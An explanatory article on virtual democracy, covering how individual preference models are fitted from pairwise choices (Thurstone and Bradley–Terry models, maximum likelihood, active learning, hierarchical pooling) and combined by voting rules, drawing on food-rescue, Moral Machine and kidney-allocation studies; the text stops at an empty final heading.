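# Learning individual preferences from pairwise judgements and combining them into a collective ranking

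## How pairwise choices become a collective ranking

Virtual democracy automates a group's decisions. Each member chooses between pairs of options in advance, and the designers use those choices to fit a model of that person's preferences. When a new decision comes up, a computer uses the models to predict how each member would rank the options, then combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) named the method in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. Its best-documented use is the distribution of donated food in Pittsburgh, and researchers have tried related methods on driverless-car dilemmas, kidney exchange and the training of language models.

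A case from Pittsburgh shows why a collective ranking can be useful. 412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that takes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses the recipient, and on a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used records of 1,760 donations over five months and a database of 380 eligible organisations. The choice of recipient affects several groups. Short drives suit the volunteers who carry the food, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so short drives also tend to send the food there.

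If the 23 contributors to the Pittsburgh project had voted on every donation, they would have had to cast more than 40,000 ballots in five months, each ranking up to 380 organisations. They could not have reused earlier ballots, because the distance to each recipient depends on the donor, and the time since each recipient last received food keeps changing.

### The four steps

A small invented example shows the procedure. A donation has arrived that could go to a pantry, a shelter or an after-school programme. These three organisations are the alternatives, meaning the options to be ranked, and a list of features describes each one. A volunteer driver, a caseworker and a dispatcher have contributed judgements.

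Before the donation arrives, the designers show each contributor two alternatives and ask which should get the food. Each choice is a pairwise judgement, such as "the pantry five minutes away over the shelter fifteen minutes away". The alternatives can be imaginary. Lee and colleagues used software to generate pairs of hypothetical recipients from eight factors, including travel time and the neighbourhood's poverty rate, and each contributor judged 40 to 50 pairs in a first session.

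**The method fits a preference function to each contributor's choices.** This function is a rule that gives every alternative a score for that person, including alternatives the person never saw. Suppose the driver's function takes the poverty rate in per cent and subtracts two points for every minute on the road. The caseworker's function doubles the poverty rate and subtracts one point per minute. The dispatcher's function takes the poverty rate and subtracts one point per minute.

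**Let each function rank the alternatives at hand.** The computer looks up the features of the three organisations and works out the scores.

| Alternative | Minutes | Poverty rate | Driver's score | Caseworker's score | Dispatcher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 5 | 10% | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Shelter | 15 | 25% | −5 | 35 | 10 |
| After-school programme | 40 | 40% | −40 | 40 | 0 |

A ranking orders the alternatives from best to worst; the driver's is pantry, shelter, programme. The next step uses only the rankings, because the contributors' scores are not on a common scale, and adding the caseworker's 40 to the dispatcher's 10 would mean little. The profile is the collection of all the contributors' rankings of the same alternatives. Here it consists of the driver's ranking, the caseworker's (programme, shelter, pantry) and the dispatcher's (shelter, pantry, programme).

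**Combine the rankings.** The contributors now become voters, and an aggregation rule turns the profile into one collective ranking. Ordering the alternatives by their number of first places leaves all three tied in this profile. The Borda count uses more of each ranking by giving an alternative one point for every alternative that a voter places below it. The shelter earns 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, the pantry 3 and the programme 2, so the shelter comes first, although only the dispatcher ranked it first.

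The shelter is also the majority winner, meaning that it beats every other alternative in head-to-head majority votes. It beats both the pantry and the programme by two votes to one. Some profiles have no majority winner, and even when there is one, the Borda count may rank another alternative first. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count, and their system shows the twelve top-ranked organisations to a dispatcher, who makes the final decision.

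### Why designers ask for pairs

Asking contributors to choose between two organisations can give more accurate estimates than asking them to mark each one out of 100, even though scores can be turned into comparisons and comparisons cannot be turned back into the original scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that scores would always be at least as good if people made the same sort of errors in both tasks, but its experiments contradict that assumption. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found across a variety of tasks that a single score was often significantly noisier than a single comparison. Comparisons gave the more accurate estimates when their own noise was low enough, so a designer cannot assume that they will do better in a new setting.

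One problem with scores is that people need careful training to know which value to give each item, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017). Even then, the scale can vary a good deal between participants, and from day to day for the same participant. Choosing between two items needs no scale, which suits contributors who have no technical background.

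The sources disagree about how much effort comparisons take. The practical guide holds that they are easier and faster than direct scoring. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which studies thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, notes that these can be cheaper and easier than comparisons, and that a comparison may be wasted on what turn out to be the two worst items. It finds comparisons far more effective for ordering the top contenders once these have been identified. Wasted comparisons are less of a concern when the aim is to fit a preference function, because a choice between two poor candidates still gives some indication of how the contributor trades driving time against need.

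Full rankings would give the designers more information per sheet of paper, but no volunteer will rank 380 organisations, which form 72,010 different pairs, by hand. Short rankings of a handful of alternatives are a more realistic substitute for pairwise comparisons. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) reports tentative evidence that they could take participants less time.

Lee and colleagues also used pairs because working through concrete cases helps people to form a view as well as to report one. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided that size should not count at all. However, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines the intuition that forced choices between two options miss important parts of what a person values, and suggests that people could state their priorities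 directly.

### Where the method comes from

The method of measuring preferences from pairwise choices began in psychology. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which considers an observer judging which of two handwriting specimens is better. Thurstone supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which he called the discriminal process, and that this reaction varies from one occasion to another. The observer will therefore sometimes prefer either one when the specimens are close in quality, but will nearly always prefer the better one when they are far apart. The proportion of times each specimen is preferred thus indicates the distance between them.

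This works for things that no instrument can measure. Thurstone wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that independence from physical measurement was perhaps the law's main characteristic, and he called its unit "frankly subjective". In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he extended the law from lifted weights and grey papers to social attitudes, as a severe test of it. He noted there that the law ideally applies to a single observer who judges every possible pair several hundred times. Nobody connected with a food charity will make that many judgements; Kahng and colleagues report roughly 100 from each contributor. Features make up for the shortage because a few weights on them determine every score, so each judgement helps to estimate the same weights, whichever two organisations it compared.

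In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model closely related to Thurstone's. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess tournaments in the 1920s. In the Bradley–Terry model every item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. An item of strength 3 therefore has a three in four chance of beating an item of strength 1. Both this model and Thurstone's are random utility models, in which a person's score for an alternative varies by chance around a fixed value. When two alternatives have similar values, the person will therefore sometimes choose the one with the lower value.

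Work on combining preferences is older than work on learning them. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet studied elections in eighteenth-century France. The points count is named after Borda, and many authors call the majority winner the Condorcet winner. Both men had in mind ballots filled in by living voters.

The proposal to fill in the ballots by machine came from work on artificial intelligence. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) asked how a system should act when people disagree about which moral considerations count. One possibility they listed was "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". They argued that the result might be morally better than any individual's judgement, for example because one person's peculiar mistakes would cancel out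 in the aggregate. That is a reasonable hope for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice shared by most contributors would remain, because the voting rule cannot distinguish it from a considered view.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the suggestion into a working system. They used 18,254,285 pairwise judgements from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, collected by the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do when every option would cost lives. Their procedure also has four steps, though different ones. After fitting a model to each person, they condensed all the models into one and applied the voting rule to the preferences it implied. Kahng and colleagues explain that the extra step is needed because a car in an emergency has no time to consult more than a million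 models. The Pittsburgh system has few voters and can take several seconds over a donation, so it keeps and consults every individual model. Procaccia (2026), a co-author of all three systems papers from 2017 to 2019, still teaches the framework at Harvard, with food rescue as the worked example, in three stages: data collection, learning and aggregation.

### Polls, live votes and single models

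Pollsters ask similar questions only to learn what people think. The Moral Machine began the same way, as a study of how people judge such dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues started from the observation that the same answers could also be used to make decisions, including decisions about situations no respondent had seen.

In a live vote, people judge the actual alternatives being decided on. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* presents methods that approximate a Borda ranking or find a near-majority winner from a small number of comparisons per person. Extrapolating from its experiments, the paper estimates that 1,000 participants could rank 100 ideas to within an error of 0.05 with 19 comparisons each, or 0.1 with eight. Almost all the topics it studied had a majority winner. Live voting avoids the errors that can come from modelling participants' preferences, but each new decision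 requires another round of voting.

On Polis and Remesh, which host online deliberation among thousands of people, participants vote on some of each other's statements, and the platforms increasingly use models to predict the votes they did not cast. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy on individual votes can differ substantially in how well they preserve the overall pattern of agreement and conflict. This problem is greater in virtual democracy because it predicts every vote.

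The last related approach is the pooled model, which fits a single preference function to everyone's judgements together. Developers of language models commonly use this approach to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. Freedman and colleagues did something similar for kidney exchange. They had 289 online workers compare eight types of patient, then derived one set of weights for breaking ties between equally good matchings. Noothigattu and colleagues note that this scheme involves no voting. Disagreement among the workers affects the weights, but the scheme does not count each worker's ranking separately.

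Modelling people separately requires more data from each person. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) favours individual models because averaging can underweight minority preferences. For the Moral Machine data, however, it used countries as the voters because it found that 13 comparisons per respondent were too few for accurate individual models.

### Three questions

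Anyone asked to accept such a ranking needs to know whether each preference function matches the person it stands for, whether the choice of voting rule is defensible, and whom the designers asked. Kahng and colleagues report that the functions in Pittsburgh predicted about nine in ten pairwise judgements, which leaves room for many misplaced organisations in a list of 380. No voting rule has every desirable property, so the designers have to give reasons for the one they picked. Lee and colleagues recruited donors, volunteers, charity staff and employees of the recipient organisations, and relied on the last group to represent the people who would eat the food.

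## What a pairwise choice reveals about a person's preferences

In the invented example, the volunteer driver might choose a pantry five minutes away over a shelter fifteen minutes away. The system records the choice but not the reason for it, and at least four reasons are possible. The driver may have a settled preference for short trips and would choose the pantry again next month. The driver may believe that the pantry morally ought to get the food, even though they would rather visit the shelter. They may be guessing about something the description doesn't mention, perhaps that the pantry has a refrigerator. Or they may find the two equally good, or impossible to compare, and have picked one only because the form required an answer.

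*Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) points out that preferences are mental states that nobody can measure directly. A person's answers may also reflect worries about how they will look to others. Careful wording can help separate a preference from a moral judgement. For example, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, rather than which one they would give it to.

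A pairwise choice can reflect a person's biases or assumptions about missing facts as well as their values. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Some suspected that they were biased, for instance towards patients with dependents because they were parents too, and imagined that an AI system could be more objective. A model fitted to their choices would learn the inclination they distrusted. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change them. Such a person may make different assumptions about a patient at different times, and so choose differently even though their values haven't changed.

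### When neither option is better

Someone who is indifferent between two options regards them as equally good, so a small improvement to either should make them prefer it. If they instead find the options incomparable, because they see no common measure for, say, a shorter drive and a poorer neighbourhood, they may still have no preference after a small improvement. A survey that requires a choice records an apparent preference in both cases.

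To measure how much this matters, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) put 15 hypothetical kidney decisions to two groups in *Indecision Modeling*. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. The other group, of 62, could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers. The researchers then tried two common ways of handling coin flips, which were to drop them or to count each as half a vote for each patient.

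| Treatment of the answers | Votes for the majority's patient | Votes for the other patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither treatment reproduces the forced answers, and statistical tests rejected both. The 83% lies between the other two figures, as it would if about seven in ten of the people who opted for a coin flip chose the majority's preferred patient when they had to pick one.

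A forced choice can also make a trivial difference look decisive. When two patients who needed a kidney were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four, participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the one who drank less. When they could flip a coin instead, most preferred to do so. A model trained on the forced choices would therefore penalise patients for the fourth drink, although most people would not have let it decide who got the kidney.

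People may choose to flip a coin because the two options are nearly tied, but also because they dislike both, value both highly, find each better in some ways, or don't want the responsibility. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues turned several of these reasons into models. In each model, a person scores the three possible responses (the first patient, the second patient or the coin), with some random error, and gives the one with the highest score. In the near-tie model, the score for choosing the first patient is the difference between the two patients' values, u(1) − u(2). The score for the second patient is the same difference with the sign reversed, and the coin has a fixed score, λ. The coin is therefore the most likely response when the patients' values differ by less than λ. In the model for disliking both, the score for choosing each patient is that patient's own value,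 and the coin's score is again λ.

Among the 106 people who flipped the coin at least once, the near-tie model fitted best for 29, and a model in which people value both patients highly fitted best for 22. A neural network, which does not explain the indecision, fitted best for 30. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the counts are a rough guide, but they suggest that designers should not treat every undecided contributor as indifferent.

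### Asking the same question again

Someone with a settled preference should give the same answer when asked the same question again. Boerstler and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and feature order shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

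In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the participants. The figure was 90% for the one similarly divisive pair in the first study. People therefore departed from their usual choice in about 10 to 14% of answers to divisive pairs, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

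This measure counts agreement with whichever patient the person chose more often, so someone who tossed a coin twenty times would still score about 59% on average. Two answers from the same person to the same question also disagree more than 14% of the time, and possibly as much as a quarter of the time, because either answer could be the unusual one. This rate of disagreement is more relevant to a designer who surveys people only once.

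Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under 2% of trials. Their unusual answers also took longer than their usual ones, at 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. The number of differences between the patients explained little, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. How close the two patients were in a person's own weighting mattered more, with closer pairs getting less stable answers. This is a problem because close comparisons also provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Some surveys use active learning, which picks each new question based on earlier answers. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), its effectiveness depends on the designer's assumptions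 about the person's preferences, and anyone using it should consider how much the answers are likely to vary.

A larger retest gave similar results. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average they changed 6 to 20% of their answers, and changed the fewest when seven of eight features favoured the same patient. The 404 came from 1,410 participants, so they may be more diligent than most.

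People also change their moral judgments outside kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, six to eight days apart, about dilemmas in which sacrificing some people would save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8 to 20% of participants switched between approving and disapproving of the sacrifice.

The people in the kidney studies judged hypothetical cases in which they had no stake. Staff and volunteers at a food charity know the work first-hand, so their answers might be steadier, but a designer would have to retest them to find out.

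### How people arrive at a choice

The interviews by Keswani and colleagues help explain why some comparisons are hard. Participants first said which features should count, then explained their choices in three pairs. Two of the pairs came from the earlier retest, where many people had changed their answers. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. One would not distinguish between a parent of one child and a parent of two, because they thought the suffering would be enormous in either case. Others counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young, or ignored small differences in waiting time. Some decided hard cases on a single feature, while others awarded points. One gave a patient three points, for dependents, life expectancy and normal weight, and gave the other patient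 two, then counted dependents and life expectancy more heavily.

Many researchers use a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, as the three functions in the invented example do. A linear model with one weight for the number of children cannot represent a person for whom a second child makes no difference, or one for whom children matter only if the patient is young. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models do not accurately capture how people reason about moral decisions.

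The evidence on prediction is less clear. Many interviewees said that adding up weights came closest to describing their method, though they could give only relative weights. Boerstler and colleagues also found that differences between the patients were enough for their model, and that adding each patient's own values did not improve the fit. A linear model may therefore predict most choices well while misdescribing the reasoning behind them. Such a model could be acceptable for estimating a person's vote, but it would be a poor basis for explaining the estimated vote to that person. When explaining their choices, the interviewees may also have left out considerations that influenced them.

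### How the question shapes the answer

A survey can reveal trade-offs only among the features it shows, and showing a feature can prompt people to use it. One interviewee said that a transplant patient's working hours should not matter, but later saw them in a comparison and treated them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

Background information can frame a decision in a similar way. The interviewers told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several participants then decided that time on the waiting list counted only within that range. They might have chosen another rule if the introduction had been different. The form of the question matters too. Keswani and colleagues cite research on economic preferences in which people decided differently when choosing between two profiles than when filling in a missing value to make the profiles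 equal.

McElfresh and colleagues describe the effects of question order and of the set of choices as well known, but they did not test them. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the questions, which prevents a single order from biasing all the answers. However, some of the instability they measured may come from changes in the order rather than from people changing their minds.

The effect of vividness is harder to assess because the kidney studies described patients by short lists of features, without photographs or life stories. Participants sometimes imagined these stories themselves. One considered what ten more years would mean for a patient's family, "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". A real case history might sway people further, but these studies did not measure that.

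Designers can also ask about general principles or policies. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) asked online participants for their preferences over whole policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. Stated principles can reveal preferences that choices between individual cases cannot. Almost all the kidney interviewees volunteered that attributes such as race, gender and religion should play no part, and no choice between patients described without those attributes could have shown this. Cases are better at showing how people choose when their principles conflict. The interviewees' priorities became clear only when important features favoured different patients. The two methods can also give different results, as they did for some food-rescue participants in Pittsburgh.

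### When every option is unacceptable

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines school assignment in San Francisco, where families ranked existing schools and an algorithm satisfied those rankings as far as places allowed. The district introduced the system in 2011 to promote fair access and diverse classrooms, and voted in 2018 to redesign it. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good education. Parents could not express that demand by ranking the district's 72 elementary schools. Robertson and Salehi report that the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice.

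Predicted pairwise choices depend only on the differences between scores. The caseworker's function gave the three organisations 15, 35 and 40, and subtracting 1,000 from each score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. No number of pairwise judgements can therefore distinguish a contributor who likes all three organisations from one who thinks all three would waste the food.

The objection is weaker for food rescue than for school assignment. Parents compete for places for their own children, with unequal amounts of time and transport, whereas many contributors to a food charity are judging where to send food for other people. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when participants have relatively equal power and resources, and they cite the Pittsburgh project. But a contributor who thinks the charity should find donors in poorer neighbourhoods still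 cannot express that view by choosing between two recipients.

Letting contributors choose the features is a partial remedy. The model then includes their own reasons and leaves out those they reject. However, this adds no new options, and estimating the weight of each extra feature requires more judgements.

A "neither" button can show that someone rejects both options, because it lets them compare each one with a fixed alternative. The wording has to distinguish the possible reasons for not choosing an option. A single coin-flip button does not do this, and separate answers for "equally good", "cannot compare", "neither is acceptable" and "I need to know more" would be clearer. The food still has to go somewhere, though, and a "neither" answer does not show what the person would have wanted.

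Deliberation before the survey helps people who would otherwise guess or answer from half-formed views. Four of the 20 kidney interviewees changed an opinion during the discussion, and Keswani and colleagues suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Discussion can also spread prejudice. San Francisco parents often consulted other parents about schools, and advantaged white parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools they regarded as the best, which were often those with more white and advantaged pupils.

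Open-ended proposals address the limits of a fixed menu most directly. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out that voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could not choose an intermediate arrangement, even if one would have had more support. They collected written opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents, then used a language model to draft new statements and predict how well each would represent each participant. They matched a new sample of 100 people to the five resulting statements, and 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is good evidence that a system can find positions that nobody had put on the menu. However, drafting a statement is much easier than opening a school, and the method still depends on predicted preferences.

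### Finding a preference or forming one

Retesting is most straightforward if people have stable preferences, as the random utility models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry assume. On a rival view, people often construct a preference while answering. The extreme case is what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no stable opinion on the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers help to train a language model. Raters must judge even generic greetings, which give them no basis for a preference, but their judgements probably do reflect stable preferences when answers clearly differ in quality.

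Much of the retest evidence fits either view. A random utility model predicts that even people with fixed values will waver on close pairs and answer easy ones consistently. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions. In the second study, a person's models agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 89% for an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly. They took the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. Ordinary noise would also produce such a gap, because the imaginary participant made no errors.

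A steady drift in one direction would be better evidence that people construct their preferences as they answer. In the larger retest, Keswani and colleagues found that people with more stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Agreement between models was also lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The interviews are clearer evidence because people changed their minds aloud while giving reasons, much like the Pittsburgh volunteer who decided that an organisation's size should not count. Most likely, people bring settled views to easy comparisons and work out at least some of the hard ones on the spot.

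If people's values are fixed, designers should repeat the hard questions and weight every answer equally so that errors average out. If people are still forming their preferences, averaging would mix abandoned opinions with considered ones, so later answers would deserve more weight, and contributors would need chances to revise their fitted models as their views developed. Keswani and colleagues list techniques for each situation but stress that choices alone rarely show which situation applies. They recommend also collecting people's reasons, and suggest showing some participants where their answers conflict. A designer could repeat a few close pairs some days apart, show contributors any answers that differ, and ask whether they made a mistake or changed their minds.

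## Fitting a preference function to one person's choices

Designers see a contributor's choices but never the weights behind them, and people who answer the same question twice sometimes choose differently. A fitting method therefore has to work back to the weights while allowing for answers that go against them. The linear random utility model does this by treating a person's score for an alternative as a weighted sum of its features plus some random noise. For an alternative *a* with features a₁, a₂ and so on, the score is

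w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + noise

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the person's weights. The sum without the noise is the alternative's value, v(a). The person chooses *a* over *b* when *a* has the higher score, noise included.

How often that happens depends on the noise. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which gives each alternative independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of ½. The difference between two such noises has a variance of 1, so the chance of choosing *a* is

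P(a over b) = Φ(v(a) − v(b))

where Φ(t) is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a slightly lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, which leads to the logistic function:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(a) − v(b)))

This is the formula of strengths divided by their sum, with e^v(a) as the strength of *a*.

Suppose the volunteer driver's weights are 0.2 for each percentage point of poverty and −0.4 for each minute on the road. The pantry then has a value of 0, the shelter −1 and the after-school programme −8. The pantry's value is 1 higher than the shelter's, so the driver would choose the pantry over the shelter about 84% of the time under Thurstone–Mosteller and 73% under Bradley–Terry. Under either model, the driver would almost never choose the programme.

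The gap between 84% and 73% comes mostly from the models' different scales. Logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 instead of 1, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same answers will have larger weights, and a difference of 1.67 on its scale gives 84%. The two models then make similar predictions, although Bradley–Terry gives a slightly higher probability that the person will choose a much worse alternative.

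### Finding the weights

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For any set of weights, the model gives a probability for each choice the person made. Multiplying these together gives the likelihood, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = Σ log Φ(v(chosen) − v(rejected))

For example, a contributor might judge ten pairs in which one organisation is ten minutes nearer and everything else is equal, and pick the nearer one eight times. If driving time has zero weight, each choice has a probability of one half and the log-likelihood is −6.9. The log-likelihood peaks at −5.0, when the model gives the nearer organisation an 80% chance of being picked. That corresponds to a weight of −0.084 per minute under Thurstone–Mosteller and −0.139 under Bradley–Terry.

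With more features, the computer has to search for the peak of the log-likelihood, and it can approach the best fit from any starting point by continuing to move uphill. The search can't get stuck on a lower peak because the log-likelihood is concave. This follows because log Φ is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, and each value is a weighted sum of the features. Along the straight line from any point to a higher one, a concave surface never dips below a straight ramp joining the two heights, so it rises from the first step and the lower point can't be a peak. The same argument holds when the logistic function replaces Φ.

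Sometimes no set of weights fits best. If the contributor had picked the nearer organisation all ten times, a larger weight would always fit better and the estimate would grow without limit. The same happens whenever some set of weights reproduces every answer, which is common when there are few answers. Noothigattu and colleagues described each Moral Machine alternative by 23 features and had about 14 answers per person, so many sets of weights could usually match all of a person's choices. Designers can deal with this by adding a penalty for large weights, but this assumes that moderate weights are more plausible.

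### What the choices leave open

Choices depend only on differences in value, so they cannot determine the zero point of a contributor's preference function, however many questions the contributor answers. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore left out the constant term that most regression models include. For the same reason, we cannot learn the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. If both organisations in every question would receive the same kind of food, the answers contain no information about how the contributor would treat different kinds.

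Overlapping features cause a similar problem. One of the 23 Moral Machine features is the total number of characters, which is the sum of the counts of 20 character types. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from each of the 20 other weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The weight on "pregnant woman" by itself can therefore be a badly misleading measure of how much a person values pregnant women.

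Scale is harder to interpret, because the size of the weights depends on both how strongly a person feels and how consistently they answer. A contributor who picks the nearer organisation 99 times in 100 gets a weight of −0.233 per minute, nearly three times that of the contributor who does so eight times in ten. The more consistent contributor may care more about short drives, or may care exactly as much and answer more carefully. Doubling both the weights and the spread of the noise would leave every probability unchanged, so the model fixes the spread by assumption. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because more answers only give a more precise estimate of the same probabilities.

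The ratios between weights do not depend on this assumption. The driver's weights of 0.2 and −0.4 mean that one extra minute cancels out two percentage points of poverty, and they would mean the same if both were five times as large. The driver's ranking would not change either, so a Borda count over individual rankings is unaffected. The scale matters if designers average the fitted weights, because consistent contributors then have more influence. It also matters if someone interprets choice probabilities as measures of worth. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that in kidney exchange, a 0.9 probability that people prefer a young patient to an old one does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

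Response times could help to separate strength of feeling from consistency. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) studied 22,451 Moral Machine judgements by 1,727 people in the United States, and found that people answered faster when the fitted model predicted their choice with more certainty. The researchers suggested using response times to fit the model, since a quick answer may indicate a large difference in value. But it may also mean the person was hurrying, so a designer would need to compare each person's times with their own average.

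### How many answers are enough

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on simulated voters, because only a simulation provides true preferences to compare with the estimates. They gave each of 20 voters random weights on ten features and generated noisy choices between random pairs. After fitting a model to each voter, they drew sets of five alternatives and compared the Borda winner under the fitted models with the winner under the true ones. The two agreed in 84.3% of cases when each voter had made 30 comparisons and in 92.4% with 100, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

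These figures are close to a best case. The researchers generated the choices with the same Thurstone–Mosteller model that they then fitted, so no simulated voter used a threshold, considered an unlisted feature or changed their mind. The noise was also mild, and with the settings they describe it would reverse only about 6% of answers. The figures also measure whether the group's winner is right, which is easier than getting each voter's preferences right because 20 people's errors partly cancel out. The 84.3% figure could therefore noticeably overstate how good the fitted models of individuals are.

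Noothigattu and colleagues conclude from their curve that 14 answers may be too few for truly accurate models. They could not run the same test on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows which alternative 1.3 million real people would have chosen. With real people, designers can instead hold out some judgements from the fitting and then check how many the model predicts. The models of the Pittsburgh contributors, who each answered many more questions, did well on this test, but few survey designers can count on people answering that many.

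### Choosing better questions

Active learning aims to learn more from a few answers by using the earlier ones to choose each new question. After each answer, the computer refits the model and may then ask about the two alternatives with the closest predicted scores. A Bayesian version keeps a range of preference functions consistent with the answers so far and asks about the pair that should narrow that range the most. Asking about a pair that all the plausible functions rank in the same order would add little information.

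*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* compares both methods with random questioning on simulated people who each answer up to 50 questions. When a person's preferences stayed fixed and the linear model was correct, the questions chosen by the two methods always gave more accurate models. This advantage became less reliable when preferences changed partway through. In one scenario, a person at first weighed every feature and later considered only the most important one. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither method beat random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes they did worse. Both methods were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer reflected the person's views.

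Using the wrong kind of model also removed most of the benefit. When simulated people followed if-then rules, or relied on many features that the survey left out, chosen and random questions performed about equally well. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise if people had stable weights and made mistakes only when two values were close, but it had almost no advantage if their weights shifted from one question to the next.

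No human took part in these tests, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. A cautious designer could choose some questions and draw the rest at random. The random questions would limit the damage from a wrong assumption and make a fairer test set, since questions picked for being close are harder to predict than the cases the system will usually face.

### Borrowing from other people

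A different remedy is to use other contributors' answers to fill the gaps in one person's. In a hierarchical model, each person's weights come from a bell curve around a group average. The computer estimates the average, the spread and every individual's weights together. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. If people who place a high value on infants usually place a high value on pregnant women, an answer about infants gives some information about a person's weights for both.

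Kim and colleagues applied this to the Moral Machine. They replaced the characters with shared traits, so that a female doctor counted as "female" and "doctor". This reduced the number of weights and let an answer about one character inform predictions about others with the same traits. They then fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. Its accuracy rose as they increased the group from four people to 128. A version that fitted each person separately did not improve, because it used only that person's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the result as a likely remedy for their own shortage of answers.

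Pulling estimates toward the group average mainly harms people who differ from the group. Suppose the driver's own answers point to a weight of −0.4 per minute, but the average among contributors is −0.1. If the uncertainty in the driver's estimate equals the variation among contributors, the model's estimate is halfway between the two, at −0.25. With the weight on poverty still at 0.2, the shelter now has a value of 1.25 and the pantry 0.75. The driver's predicted vote has changed from the pantry to the shelter only because other people mind driving less. With four times as many answers from the driver, the estimate would be about −0.34 and the pantry would rank first again. With the original number of answers, a contributor whose own answers point to −0.12 would have moved only to −0.11.

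Borrowing can therefore reduce the average error while making predictions worse for the people whose disagreement matters most in a vote. It also tends to make the predicted rankings more alike than the real ones. These effects depend heavily on how designers define the group. If they put a few recipients in with many donors, the recipients' estimates move towards the donors' views. A single bell curve also fits two opposing camps poorly, because the average lies between them and may not match anyone's views.

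### Personalised reward models

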